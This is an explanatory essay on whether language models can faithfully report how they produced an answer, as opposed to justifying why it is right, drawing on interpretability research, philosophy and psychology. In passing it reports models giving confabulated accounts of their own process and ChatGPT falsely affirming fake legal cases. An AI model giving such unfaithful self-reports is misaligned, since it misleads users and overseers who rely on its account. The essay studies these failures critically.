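# Can neural models report how they produced an output, as well as explain why it is right?

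## Two questions about an output: how it was produced and why it holds

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot can ask how the model arrived at it and why it is right. The model usually responds fluently to both questions, and the two explanations can read much alike. But the first is about the computation that produced the answer, while the second is about the subject of the original question, such as arithmetic, medicine or law.

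Suppose a user asks whether 4,374 is divisible by 9, and the model answers that it is. The answer is correct, and elementary arithmetic gives the reason. The digits 4, 3, 7 and 4 add up to 18, which is a multiple of 9, and any whole number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. This rule works because every power of ten leaves remainder 1 on division by 9: 10 is 9 + 1, 100 is 99 + 1, and 1,000 is 999 + 1. So

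4,374 = (4 × 999 + 3 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (4 + 3 + 7 + 4)

and since the left-hand bracket is a multiple of 9 whatever the digits are, the digit sum alone decides the matter.

This argument is a semantic explanation, a statement of why an output is correct or reasonable. It does not refer to the model, so it is true however the model reached its answer. The model may have added the digits, divided 4,374 by 9 to get exactly 486, recalled the fact from its training text, or guessed.

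A procedural report is a statement of how a system produced a particular output. For example, "I added the digits and got 18" is a procedural report, and it is false if the model divided instead, even though the digits do add up to 18. Being able to carry out a task (procedural knowledge) does not guarantee being able to state the method as facts or rules (declarative knowledge).

The two kinds of account have different standards of accuracy. A semantic explanation is accurate if it matches the subject matter, and anyone who knows some arithmetic can check it without having seen the model. A procedural report is accurate if it matches the process that ran, which arithmetic can't verify. When an answer is wrong, a procedural report can still be true, but there can be no true explanation of why the answer is right. For example, if a model answers that 4,375 is divisible by 9 because it added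 the digits and got 18 (the sum is 19), then "I added the digits and got 18" is a true report. Camburu's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing an accurate description of a model's decision-making with correct argumentation for the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a convincing and objectively correct explanation may still misdescribe the model, because the model may have reached the same conclusion by another line of reasoning.

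Someone who asks "Why did you say that?" may want to know how an answer was produced or why it is right. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) drew this distinction in *Generating Visual Explanations*, which describes a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and writes a sentence in support. In their terms, an "introspection" explanation would be that the bird is a Western Grebe because filter 2, one of the network's internal pattern detectors, has a high activation. A "justification" explanation would be that it is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes. They built their system to give justifications because these may be more useful to people who do not know how computer vision works. Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most of them start by separating the reasons that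 favour an action from the reasons that guided the person who did it.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, thinks the question usually asks for reasons at the level of content, and that people who complain that language models "cannot explain themselves" wrongly equate explaining with tracing a mechanism. That seems right for a pupil who wants to learn the rule for 9. It is less convincing for a user who wants to know whether to trust the model on a twelve-digit number, since a model that recalled the fact about 4,374 may have no such fact to recall for the longer number. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give a case with higher stakes. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive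 but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

### What a procedural report can be about

"How did you get that?" covers at least four distinct questions, and a model could answer one of them correctly and another wrongly.

- Which factors influenced the output. A factor has influence if changing it would change the output or make it more or less likely. Camburu's example in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* is a model that gives the sentence "The movie was very good." four stars out of five. A report of this kind would name the words "very" and "good".
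- How much each factor weighed. For the same sentence, "good" might account for three of the stars and "very" for one. A report can name the right words and still get the proportions wrong.
- Which steps the model took, and in what order. Adding the digits of 4,374 and then checking whether 18 is a multiple of 9 is a sequence of steps. Two procedures can depend on the same four digits and differ completely here.
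- What the model represented internally. Partway through the computation, the numbers inside the network may encode a running total, the last digit, or a concept such as Paris. A report about such a state can be true even if the state had no effect on the answer.

Reports of steps are often the easiest to write convincingly, because human writing is full of them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The reply listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. In the last, the model claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Other parts of the list are more plausible. The remark about choosing a simple rhyme scheme, for instance, could correspond to something real, since the rhymes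 in the opening lines became input to the lines that followed. Comșa and Shanahan nonetheless think the whole account is most plausibly an imitation of how human authors describe their work.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The openly available model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts what happens inside a model. The network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and its layers revise the list one after another. The final layer's activations yield a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system uses these probabilities to pick one. It then appends that token to the text and runs the network again to produce the next one.

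Training sets the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms the activations. Initial training adjusts them until the model predicts ordinary text well. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. Experimenters use it to give a model a decision rule they know in advance, or to train it to describe its own computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) advises that anyone with much at stake should still check the descriptions from a model trained this way against more rigorous techniques.

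A model's account of its answer can come before the answer or after it. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes first. A post hoc account is one that it gives afterwards, in a further computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as probabilities. With x for the question, y for the answer, r for the reasoning text and z for the later explanation, they are

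chain of thought: r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

post hoc account: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

where "~" means that the model draws the text on the left from the distribution on the right, and the terms after the bar are what that distribution depends on. In the chain of thought, r is part of the input when the model produces y, so the reasoning text can affect the answer. It need not do so. A coherent chain, as Sun notes, may rationalise an answer without reflecting what influenced it, and the text leaves out whatever went on within each pass. In the post hoc case z comes too late to have affected y at all.

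People who use chatbots may mistake a post hoc explanation for a record of how the model produced its answer. Lincroft and colleagues included a question about this in a quiz for 61 non-experts, and the correct option was that the explanation is newly generated text, not read from a record of the model's internal steps. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model explains itself without access to information about its own prediction process. The network's design does not imply this, because a component called attention lets the computation at each token use the activations at earlier tokens. When a model writes "I added the digits", the activations from which it produced its answer are therefore still available. Experiments are needed to determine whether its report uses them. If it does, the model may have privileged access, meaning information about itself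 that an observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

### Reports that are right by luck

An account is faithful if it matches what determined the output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the account. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so will deviate from it for some inputs, which means every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no test.

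A report can be faithful by luck. Suppose a model adds the digits of 4,374 to check whether it is divisible by 9, and when the user asks how it got its answer, it writes "I added the digits". If it writes this only because texts about divisibility by 9 nearly always mention digit sums, it would have written the same sentence after dividing. The report is correct, but the process it describes didn't cause it. A report is grounded if the process or state it describes causes it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, states this condition as a counterfactual, requiring that the description would have changed accordingly if the internal state had been different. He gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true but fails the condition, because the model gives it as a result of training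 and has not inspected its own architecture.

A single correct report therefore cannot show grounding. The experimenter has to compare at least two situations in which the process differs and check whether the report differs accordingly.

### Why the true procedure is hard to establish

A model's outputs alone do not reveal the procedure that produced them. Adding digits and dividing are two ways to test divisibility, and they give the same verdict on every whole number, so no list of correct answers could show which one a model uses. This contradicts an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields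 the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal mechanism. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests limited to a model's outputs measure only whether those outputs are consistent with one another.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Answer keys cannot test faithfulness either, because a method for explaining a model also has to work on its mistakes.

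Researchers can record every activation, but interpreting the recordings is difficult, and the model may use a procedure that no textbook describes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reviews work showing that models often encode a number by its remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. One study it cites, by Nikankin and colleagues, found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules spread over different sets of neurons. None of those four remainders determines whether a number is divisible by 9. If a model judged whether 4,374 is divisible by 9 by combining such weak cues, "added", "divided", "recalled" and "guessed" would all misdescribe what it did.

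Patterns in the activations can also mislead. Earlier studies had taken periodic patterns in a network's encoding of numbers as a sign that it had learned arithmetic with remainders. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how all four networks it compared encode the numbers from 0 to 999. But in one of them, an older type of network called an LSTM, variation among numbers with the same remainder obscured the pattern, and the remainder classes overlapped.

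Sun writes that no one can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. The proxies differ in their source of knowledge about the true process.

Some studies trace the computation itself. One method is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues use in their tool. For example, an experimenter runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and copies one activation from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carried information sufficient to produce the change. This kind of tracing can provide evidence about the model's steps and internal representations, but only for the parts of the network that someone has examined.

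Other studies add something to the input that is meant to influence the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option in the multiple-choice examples always came first, and models followed the pattern in their own answers. The experimenter then knows one factor that influenced the output and can check whether the model's account mentions it, but does not know the steps between that factor and the output.

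An explanation can also help predict a model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a model's explanation of one answer to a second model, which then predicts how the first will answer a related question. An explanation that improves these predictions contains information about the first model's behaviour, but it could describe the wrong mechanism and still improve them if that mechanism usually gives the same answers as the real one.

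Experimenters can use fine-tuning to install a decision process in a model themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of the options. They then compared the weights the models reported with the ones they had instilled. A correct report may still draw on something the model stored about itself during training, without any monitoring of the choice as it happens.

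The experimenter can also alter the activations directly while the model runs. Lindsey adds a pattern that represents a known concept and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, values such interventions because the experimenter sets the true state and does not have to infer it. Ferrara points out that without such a reference, a true report and one that only sounds true get the same score. Psychologists cannot do this with people, whose internal representations they can influence only by showing or telling them things. Lindsey acknowledges that a model with an artificial pattern in its activations is in a situation that does not occur in its training or ordinary use, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary answers.

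## Arguments from philosophy, cognitive science and the design of explanation systems

Someone who has checked thousands of numbers for divisibility by 9 may see at a glance that 4,374 is divisible and be unable to say how they knew. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether such a skill is knowledge of facts that the person struggles to put into words, or something other than knowledge of facts. The answer affects what to expect when a person or a machine describes its own method.

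### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means consulting a proposition about how to act and then applying it. On this view, a good cook would always recite the recipe silently before cooking.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition. Considering a proposition is also an act, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player, for example, may recall a sound maxim that doesn't apply to the position on the board. So the agent would first have to consider a proposition about which maxims to recall, before that a proposition about how to choose among such propositions, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. Since people do act intelligently,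 Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. He took this know-how to be a disposition to perform well in varied circumstances and to notice and correct mistakes.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. They argued that the regress depends on two premises that are never true together. The first is that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it. This is false of digestion, so the premise has to be limited to intentional acts. The second is that anyone who uses knowledge of a fact contemplates the corresponding proposition. But a person who knows that a door opens when the knob turns can use this knowledge just by turning the knob, without putting anything into words. If "contemplating" covers this automatic use, then contemplating is not an intentional act,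 so it requires no further knowledge of how to do it and the regress stops.

Stanley and Williamson's own account starts from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is built like "Hannah knows where to find a newspaper", and in both cases she knows the answer to a question. She knows how to ride if, for some way of riding w, she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle. They add that she must think of w in a practical way, as riders do. Otherwise, a beginner who watches a cyclist and hears "that is a way for you to ride" would already know how to ride.

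Ryle held that a person can have a skill without being able to describe it. He treated describing a skill as a separate activity that usually comes later, since people reasoned validly before Aristotle wrote down rules for doing so. Stanley and Williamson hold that a skilled person always knows a fact about how to do the task, but may be able to express it only by demonstrating and saying "this is how". Both views therefore allow for a cyclist who rides well and cannot explain how, but they disagree about whether she knows a fact that she cannot describe in words. Neither view implies that any description she does give will match what she does.

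Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up the gap in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face among thousands, for example, and usually cannot say by which features. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he discussed cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into a curve on the side towards which they are falling. For a steady turn, elementary mechanics gives the curvature that balances a lean:

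curvature = g tan θ / v²

where θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, a quarter of the curvature is enough. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists conform to a rule of this kind without knowing it, and that learning it would not help them to ride. The formula is a good semantic explanation of why the bicycle stays up. If a cyclist offered it as an account of how she decided to steer, it would be a false procedural report.

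### How practice can separate a skill from its description

Cognitive scientists have proposed mechanisms for this gap. John Anderson's ACT theory (*The Architecture of Cognition*, 1983) divides memory into declarative knowledge, stored as facts, and procedural knowledge, stored as "productions", which are rules of the form "if the goal is G and the situation is S, do A". A beginner learning the test for 9 stores the instructions as facts. General-purpose productions then fetch one instruction at a time into working memory and carry it out, which is slow.

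Practice changes this in two ways. Proceduralisation builds the instruction into a production, so the learner no longer has to retrieve it. Composition merges productions that regularly follow one another into a single production. Eventually, the goal of testing a number directly triggers adding its digits, without the words "add the digits" entering working memory. In ACT, a production has access only to what other productions leave in working memory, not to their contents, so a person can report the results of a practised step but not the rule behind it.

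A practised person may still remember the original instruction as a fact and recite it when asked. But practice may have changed the procedure, for instance by adding a shortcut that skips digits that add up to 9, and the recited rule would then be out of date. Even if the rule were correct, it would come from remembering a lesson, so it would not be grounded in the procedure it described. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because they have no separate stores for facts and productions, and the same weights produce a model's answers and its descriptions of them.

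ACT describes how stated rules turn into unspoken routines. In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1993) propose a process that runs in the opposite direction, representational redescription, in which children who have mastered a behaviour later re-encode the knowledge contained in it. The new versions are available to other parts of the mind, at first without words and later in a form that the child can express. They argue that an ordinary trained network does not begin this process. Its knowledge governs its behaviour, but it cannot compare that knowledge with other rules, change it on purpose or describe it.

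An earlier experiment by Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder illustrates the process. They asked children to balance blocks, some with a hidden weight at one end, on a narrow bar. Four- and five-year-olds balanced both kinds by feel. Many six- and seven-year-olds placed every block at its midpoint and said the weighted ones could not be balanced. By eight or nine, children succeeded with both kinds again. The middle group had formed an explicit theory that things balance at their midpoint, which made them worse at the task. The theory was wrong for the weighted blocks, but a child who cited it would have correctly reported how she placed them.

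Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wrote about small networks that learned a single task and did not produce explanations. A language model learns from text in which people often state rules. It can write out the digit-sum rule without having re-encoded how it tests numbers itself, and it may have learned to do the test and to describe it from different passages. So the ability to state a rule, which is good evidence of redescription in a child, is weak evidence of it in a language model.

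### When a network knows a rule it cannot state

If a system can follow a rule without stating it, there has to be some way to tell which rule it follows. Noam Chomsky claimed that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked what makes one of them the set that guides the speaker. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, whose behaviour may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well.

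Budding's answer comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 defined tacit knowledge of a rule as something between merely conforming to the rule and looking it up in a store of explicit rules. Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description. The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do.
- Causal systematicity. If a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single component must be responsible for all of them. For example, every question about where the Eiffel Tower is should reach the answer "Paris" through the same component.
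- Syntactic structure. The inputs in the group must share some physical property that brings this component into play.

A network that had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately would give the same answers but fail the condition of causal systematicity. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of network apart by intervening, because altering a common component changes all the answers that depend on it, while altering one memorised entry changes only one answer. This answers Quine's objection, because the rule that guides the network is the one that corresponds to its causal structure.

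Davies himself thought that networks could not pass. In the networks he considered, the word "coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no property is common to all inputs about coffee. Budding argues that requiring a common property is too strict for language models. On the weaker version, inputs with similar meanings need only have similar numerical encodings, because the network can then process them in the same way. But similarity is a matter of degree, so the weaker condition has no sharp boundary.

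Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model, as evidence of causal systematicity. They located the part of the network that seemed to store a fact and edited its weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, a model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Most unrelated facts did not change. Budding considers this preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge, but notes that the edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected other facts. Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the original method had found where the fact was stored.

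The evidence also concerns single facts, and a common component for the location of the Eiffel Tower does not imply one for a method with several steps, such as adding digits and checking the sum. And a system can pass Davies's test without being able to report anything. Budding points out that a speaker may tacitly know a rule of syntax but lack the concepts needed to state it. Similarly, a model could tacitly know the digit-sum rule, use it on 4,374, and then write that it had used division.

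### Programs that could give only one kind of account

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, applied several hundred hand-written rules to advise physicians on treating infections. A physician could type WHY in response to a question from the program. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which the question is whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types WHY three times. The first reply is that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, the second that this bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and the third that this bears on which organism is causing the meningitis. Each reply includes the relevant rule. The last rule assigns a strength of 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.2 to *Klebsiella* if the patient is on steroids and certain other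 conditions hold.

These replies are grounded procedural reports, because MYCIN generated them from the rules it was applying at that moment. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature began as a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in programming code, and the group then devised a way to translate the rules into English for physicians. The reports describe the program's reasoning, which could differ from a physician's. Scott, Clancey and colleagues note in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that such a system need not be a psychological model.

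MYCIN could not give the reasons for its rules. Clancey's example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule mentions only the child's age and the drug. MYCIN also could not explain why it considered one possible diagnosis before another. It often tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had typed the rules in, so an accurate report of its procedure would have given no medical reason for the order.

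Physicians had a similar difficulty. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. Clancey's explanation, which is close to Anderson's, is that experts stop going through the steps between the data and the conclusion because those steps stay the same from case to case.

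Clancey then wrote a program that supplied the missing reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. MYCIN did not use these causal explanations to reach its diagnoses. Clancey thought reasoning through the causal steps would often be a poor way to diagnose, because many of them can't be observed and physicians infer them only after making a diagnosis.

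Clancey also describes a false explanation that is helpful. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Researchers later discredited this explanation for the low glucose, but it still works as a memory aid.

Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's calcium level was above 10, but not why high calcium calls for a lower dose. The reason is that calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The program can run without the reasons the programmer needed to write it, which Swartout compares to a cook baking a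 cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution, a system called XPLAIN, preserved the programmer's reasons by having a computer do the programming. XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into smaller goals, such as anticipating toxicity, until it reached operations that the computer could carry out directly. At each stage it drew on medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN kept the whole tree of goals, and when a physician asked why the program was doing something, it found the current step and worked out an answer from the goals and principles that had led to it.

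XPLAIN's justifications could therefore be traced to how the program was created. Training a neural network leaves no comparable record, because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors and doesn't derive each adjustment from a reason. Even a hand-written rule may have no single correct justification. Looking back on MYCIN a decade later in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) rejected his earlier view that a rule's justification is an objective record of why it is correct. He now called it a design rationale, and thought that people could give any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

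Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, deliberately separated explanation from the system's reasoning. They thought a trace of the steps mainly suits the engineers who maintain a system, and that users often need an argument that substantially reorganises the reasoning and adds other information. Their program REX left the original system unchanged. Once that system had reached a conclusion, REX worked out its own route from the data to the same conclusion. This can produce a better semantic explanation, but a user would be wrong to take it for a record of the system's reasoning. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that justifications can also be deceptive. A justification that cites the eminent physicians who contributed to a program may persuade people to rely on the program without describing its limitations.

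The bird-naming system of Hendricks and colleagues is a neural example of the same choice. Its sentence generator had two training goals. One was to predict the sentences that people had written about each photograph, and the other was to write sentences from which a separate network could guess the species. Training minimises

L − λ E[R(w)], with R(w) = p(C | w)

where L is the error in predicting the human sentences, w is a sentence that the generator writes, C is the correct species, E is the average over such sentences, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. Neither term compares the sentence with whatever led the classifier to its answer. The human sentences, five for each of 11,788 photographs, were also plain descriptions, whose writers were not trying to explain a classification.

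The generator receives the classifier's visual features and the predicted species, so it does have some information from inside the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues expected the species to help with details that are hard to make out. For instance, a generator that would otherwise mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow could use the fact that the species has red eyes. The resulting sentence may be true of the bird even if the eye played no part in the classification. Similarly, Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that explanations drawing on a network's internal information may be partly grounded in the decision process, but are not guaranteed to come from the same operations as the decision.

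### Whether models should meet a higher standard than people

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's account of its own answer is not an explanation of it. The model produces the account by running again and predicting more text. To describe how the answer arose, it would need access to facts about the earlier computation, such as the activations involved, and Sarkar holds that it has no such access. He calls these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to explain. He applies the same argument to prompts that ask for an answer and an explanation together.

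The claim about access is the weak point, because attention keeps the activations behind the answer available while the model writes its account. One of Sarkar's main examples also concerns a false statement about the law, rather than about how ChatGPT produced its output. Lawyers in New York asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it answered that they were. Anyone with a legal database could have checked that answer without knowing how ChatGPT worked.

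A more general objection to Sarkar's standard is that people explain their actions by giving reasons and hardly ever mention neurons, so it seems unfair to demand more of a model. Sarkar grants that human explanations rarely describe low-level mechanisms and still work well in everyday life. He also thinks that users often need a different kind of explanation. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is far more useful than explaining how the model came up with it.

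But the reasons people give for their actions can differ from the reasons they acted on. Suppose a manager turns down an applicant and says it was because the applicant has no driving licence, which the job requires. If the manager would have hired someone else without a licence, that wasn't why the applicant was rejected, even though it is a good reason. We can see this without knowing anything about the manager's brain. Donald Davidson made the general point in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. The comparison with people therefore supports letting models describe their procedures in terms of reasons, but not accepting reasons that had no influence, even though people often give such reasons, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

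How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Sheh and Monteath think that when a service robot has surprised its user, an explanation the user will understand may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. They require an explanation that comes from the actual decision process for applications such as self-driving cars, where investigators may need to establish what went wrong.

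### Whether reasons depend on how someone found the answer

Another objection is that the two kinds of account are not as separate as they look. The divisibility of 4,374 by 9 follows from its digit sum, but it also follows from the fact that 9 × 486 = 4,374. A person who is asked for "the" reason has to choose, and may well choose the one that led to the answer. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, developed this idea using logic puzzles. In one of them, each of four statements, x₁ to x₄, is either true or false, and six conditions hold:

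1. At least one of the four is false.
2. If x₁ and x₂ are true, so is x₄.
3. If x₃ is true, so is x₁.
4. If x₃ and x₄ are true, so is x₂.
5. If x₄ is true, so is x₃.
6. At least one of x₃ and x₄ is true.

The only solution is that x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ and x₄ are false. One way to find it is to start with conditions 5 and 6, which together make x₃ true, since x₄ implies x₃. Then x₁ is true by condition 3. If x₂ were true, x₄ would be too, and all four would be true, which condition 1 rules out. So x₂ is false, and by condition 4 so is x₄.

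A solver who missed this might start by guessing that x₄ is true. That makes x₃ true, then x₁ and x₂, which again breaks condition 1. So the solver goes back and makes x₄ false, and the rest follows. If asked to explain the solution, the first solver might point to x₃ and the second to x₄. Neither explanation is logically better, because the solution depends on all six conditions and all four statements.

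Kardeş and DeDeo tested the idea on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as a stand-in for human subjects. In about 32,000 runs, the model talked through a puzzle with four variables and then named one of them as the main reason for the solution. Random choice would pick each variable 25% of the time. The model named a variable 52% of the time when one of the puzzle's conditions fixed its value, and 36% of the time when the model had made a wrong assumption about it and had to go back.

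The search therefore influences the chosen reason, but only modestly. The prompt also asked the model to identify its own wrong assumptions, so the evidence about how it searched came partly from the model's own account. Kardeş and DeDeo stress that the results are not evidence about people.

Even where the search influences the choice, different things make the two kinds of account true. "x₄ must be false, because otherwise all four would be true" holds whether or not anyone tried x₄, while "I tried x₄ first" is true only if the solver did so. The objection does succeed against the phrase "the main reason". Nothing in the puzzle makes one variable the main reason, so the phrase makes sense only in relation to how someone solved it. The choice among several true reasons can therefore be a clue to the procedure. If a model justifies its answer about 4,374 with the digit sum rather than the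 factor 486, it is slightly more likely to have added the digits.

### Whether a network has one procedure to report

All this assumes that there is a definite procedure for a report to match. David Marr (1982), in *Vision*, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. For a network that tests numbers for divisibility by 9, they would be:

- The computational level: what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Here, it is whether a number leaves remainder 0 on division by 9.
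- The algorithmic level: how the system represents its inputs and by what steps it gets to the output. Adding the digits and dividing are different algorithms for the same computation.
- The implementation level: how the hardware carries out those steps, which for a network means multiplying matrices on a chip.

Semantic explanations are closest to the computational level, since both concern why an answer is right. A report such as "I added the digits" belongs to the algorithmic level. Researchers can already describe the implementation completely, but that description is not the report users want. Sheh and Monteath observe that a printout of all of a network's weights and activations would count as an introspective explanation, but would be unusable for all but the most trivial problems.

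At the algorithmic level, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that explanations of a trained network have a unique target, which is an idealised explanation of the network's behaviour contained in the network itself. This idealised explanation consists of the computations the network performs on what it represents. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer. The paper also accepts that one can only interpret a network at a chosen scale of precision. "It added the digits" could be true at a coarse scale, while a finer description would include how the network kept track of the running total. These descriptions are compatible, so many different reports of a single procedure can be true.

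A network could also use several procedures at once. Budding mentions that networks are often redundant, with different layers performing similar functions. Suppose one part of a network adds the digits of 4,374 while another recalls the answer, and either alone would be enough. "I added the digits" would then be true but incomplete. An experimenter who disabled the adding would see no change in the answer and might wrongly conclude that the report was false. The network might also recall the answer for 4,374 but add digits for longer numbers, in which case a report about one output would not apply to the next.

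The procedure may also have no short description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise beyond their training examples. If the conjecture is false for some task, a model might have no accurate report to give at any level between a list of its activations and a statement of what it computes.

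The same work adapts criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for checking a report that does name something definite, such as a digit sum of 18. A pattern of activations represents the digit sum only if it carries information about the sum, the network uses that information to do its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the sum. An experimenter could test for misrepresentation by copying the pattern from a run on 4,374 into a run on 4,375, whose digits add up to 19. If the model then answers that 4,375 is divisible by 9, the digit sum was part of how it reached its answer.

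## Experiments on people's reports of their own thinking

To check people's accounts of their own thinking, psychologists usually change one feature of a situation, measure how people's behaviour changes, and ask them why they acted as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They concluded that people who give reasons for their behaviour are mostly judging which causes would be plausible, rather than remembering what influenced them.

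### Influences that people overlook

In the best known of these experiments, interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no. A shopper who said she chose her pair for its finer knit would have been wrong about the stockings as well as about why she chose them.

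In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent, or other item, that came to mind. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name the detergent Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

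Some of these reasons may have been true. If 10% of people give the expected answer without the word pair and 20% give it with the pair, about half of those who gave it with the pair would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the factor they manipulated may have been only one of several causes, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

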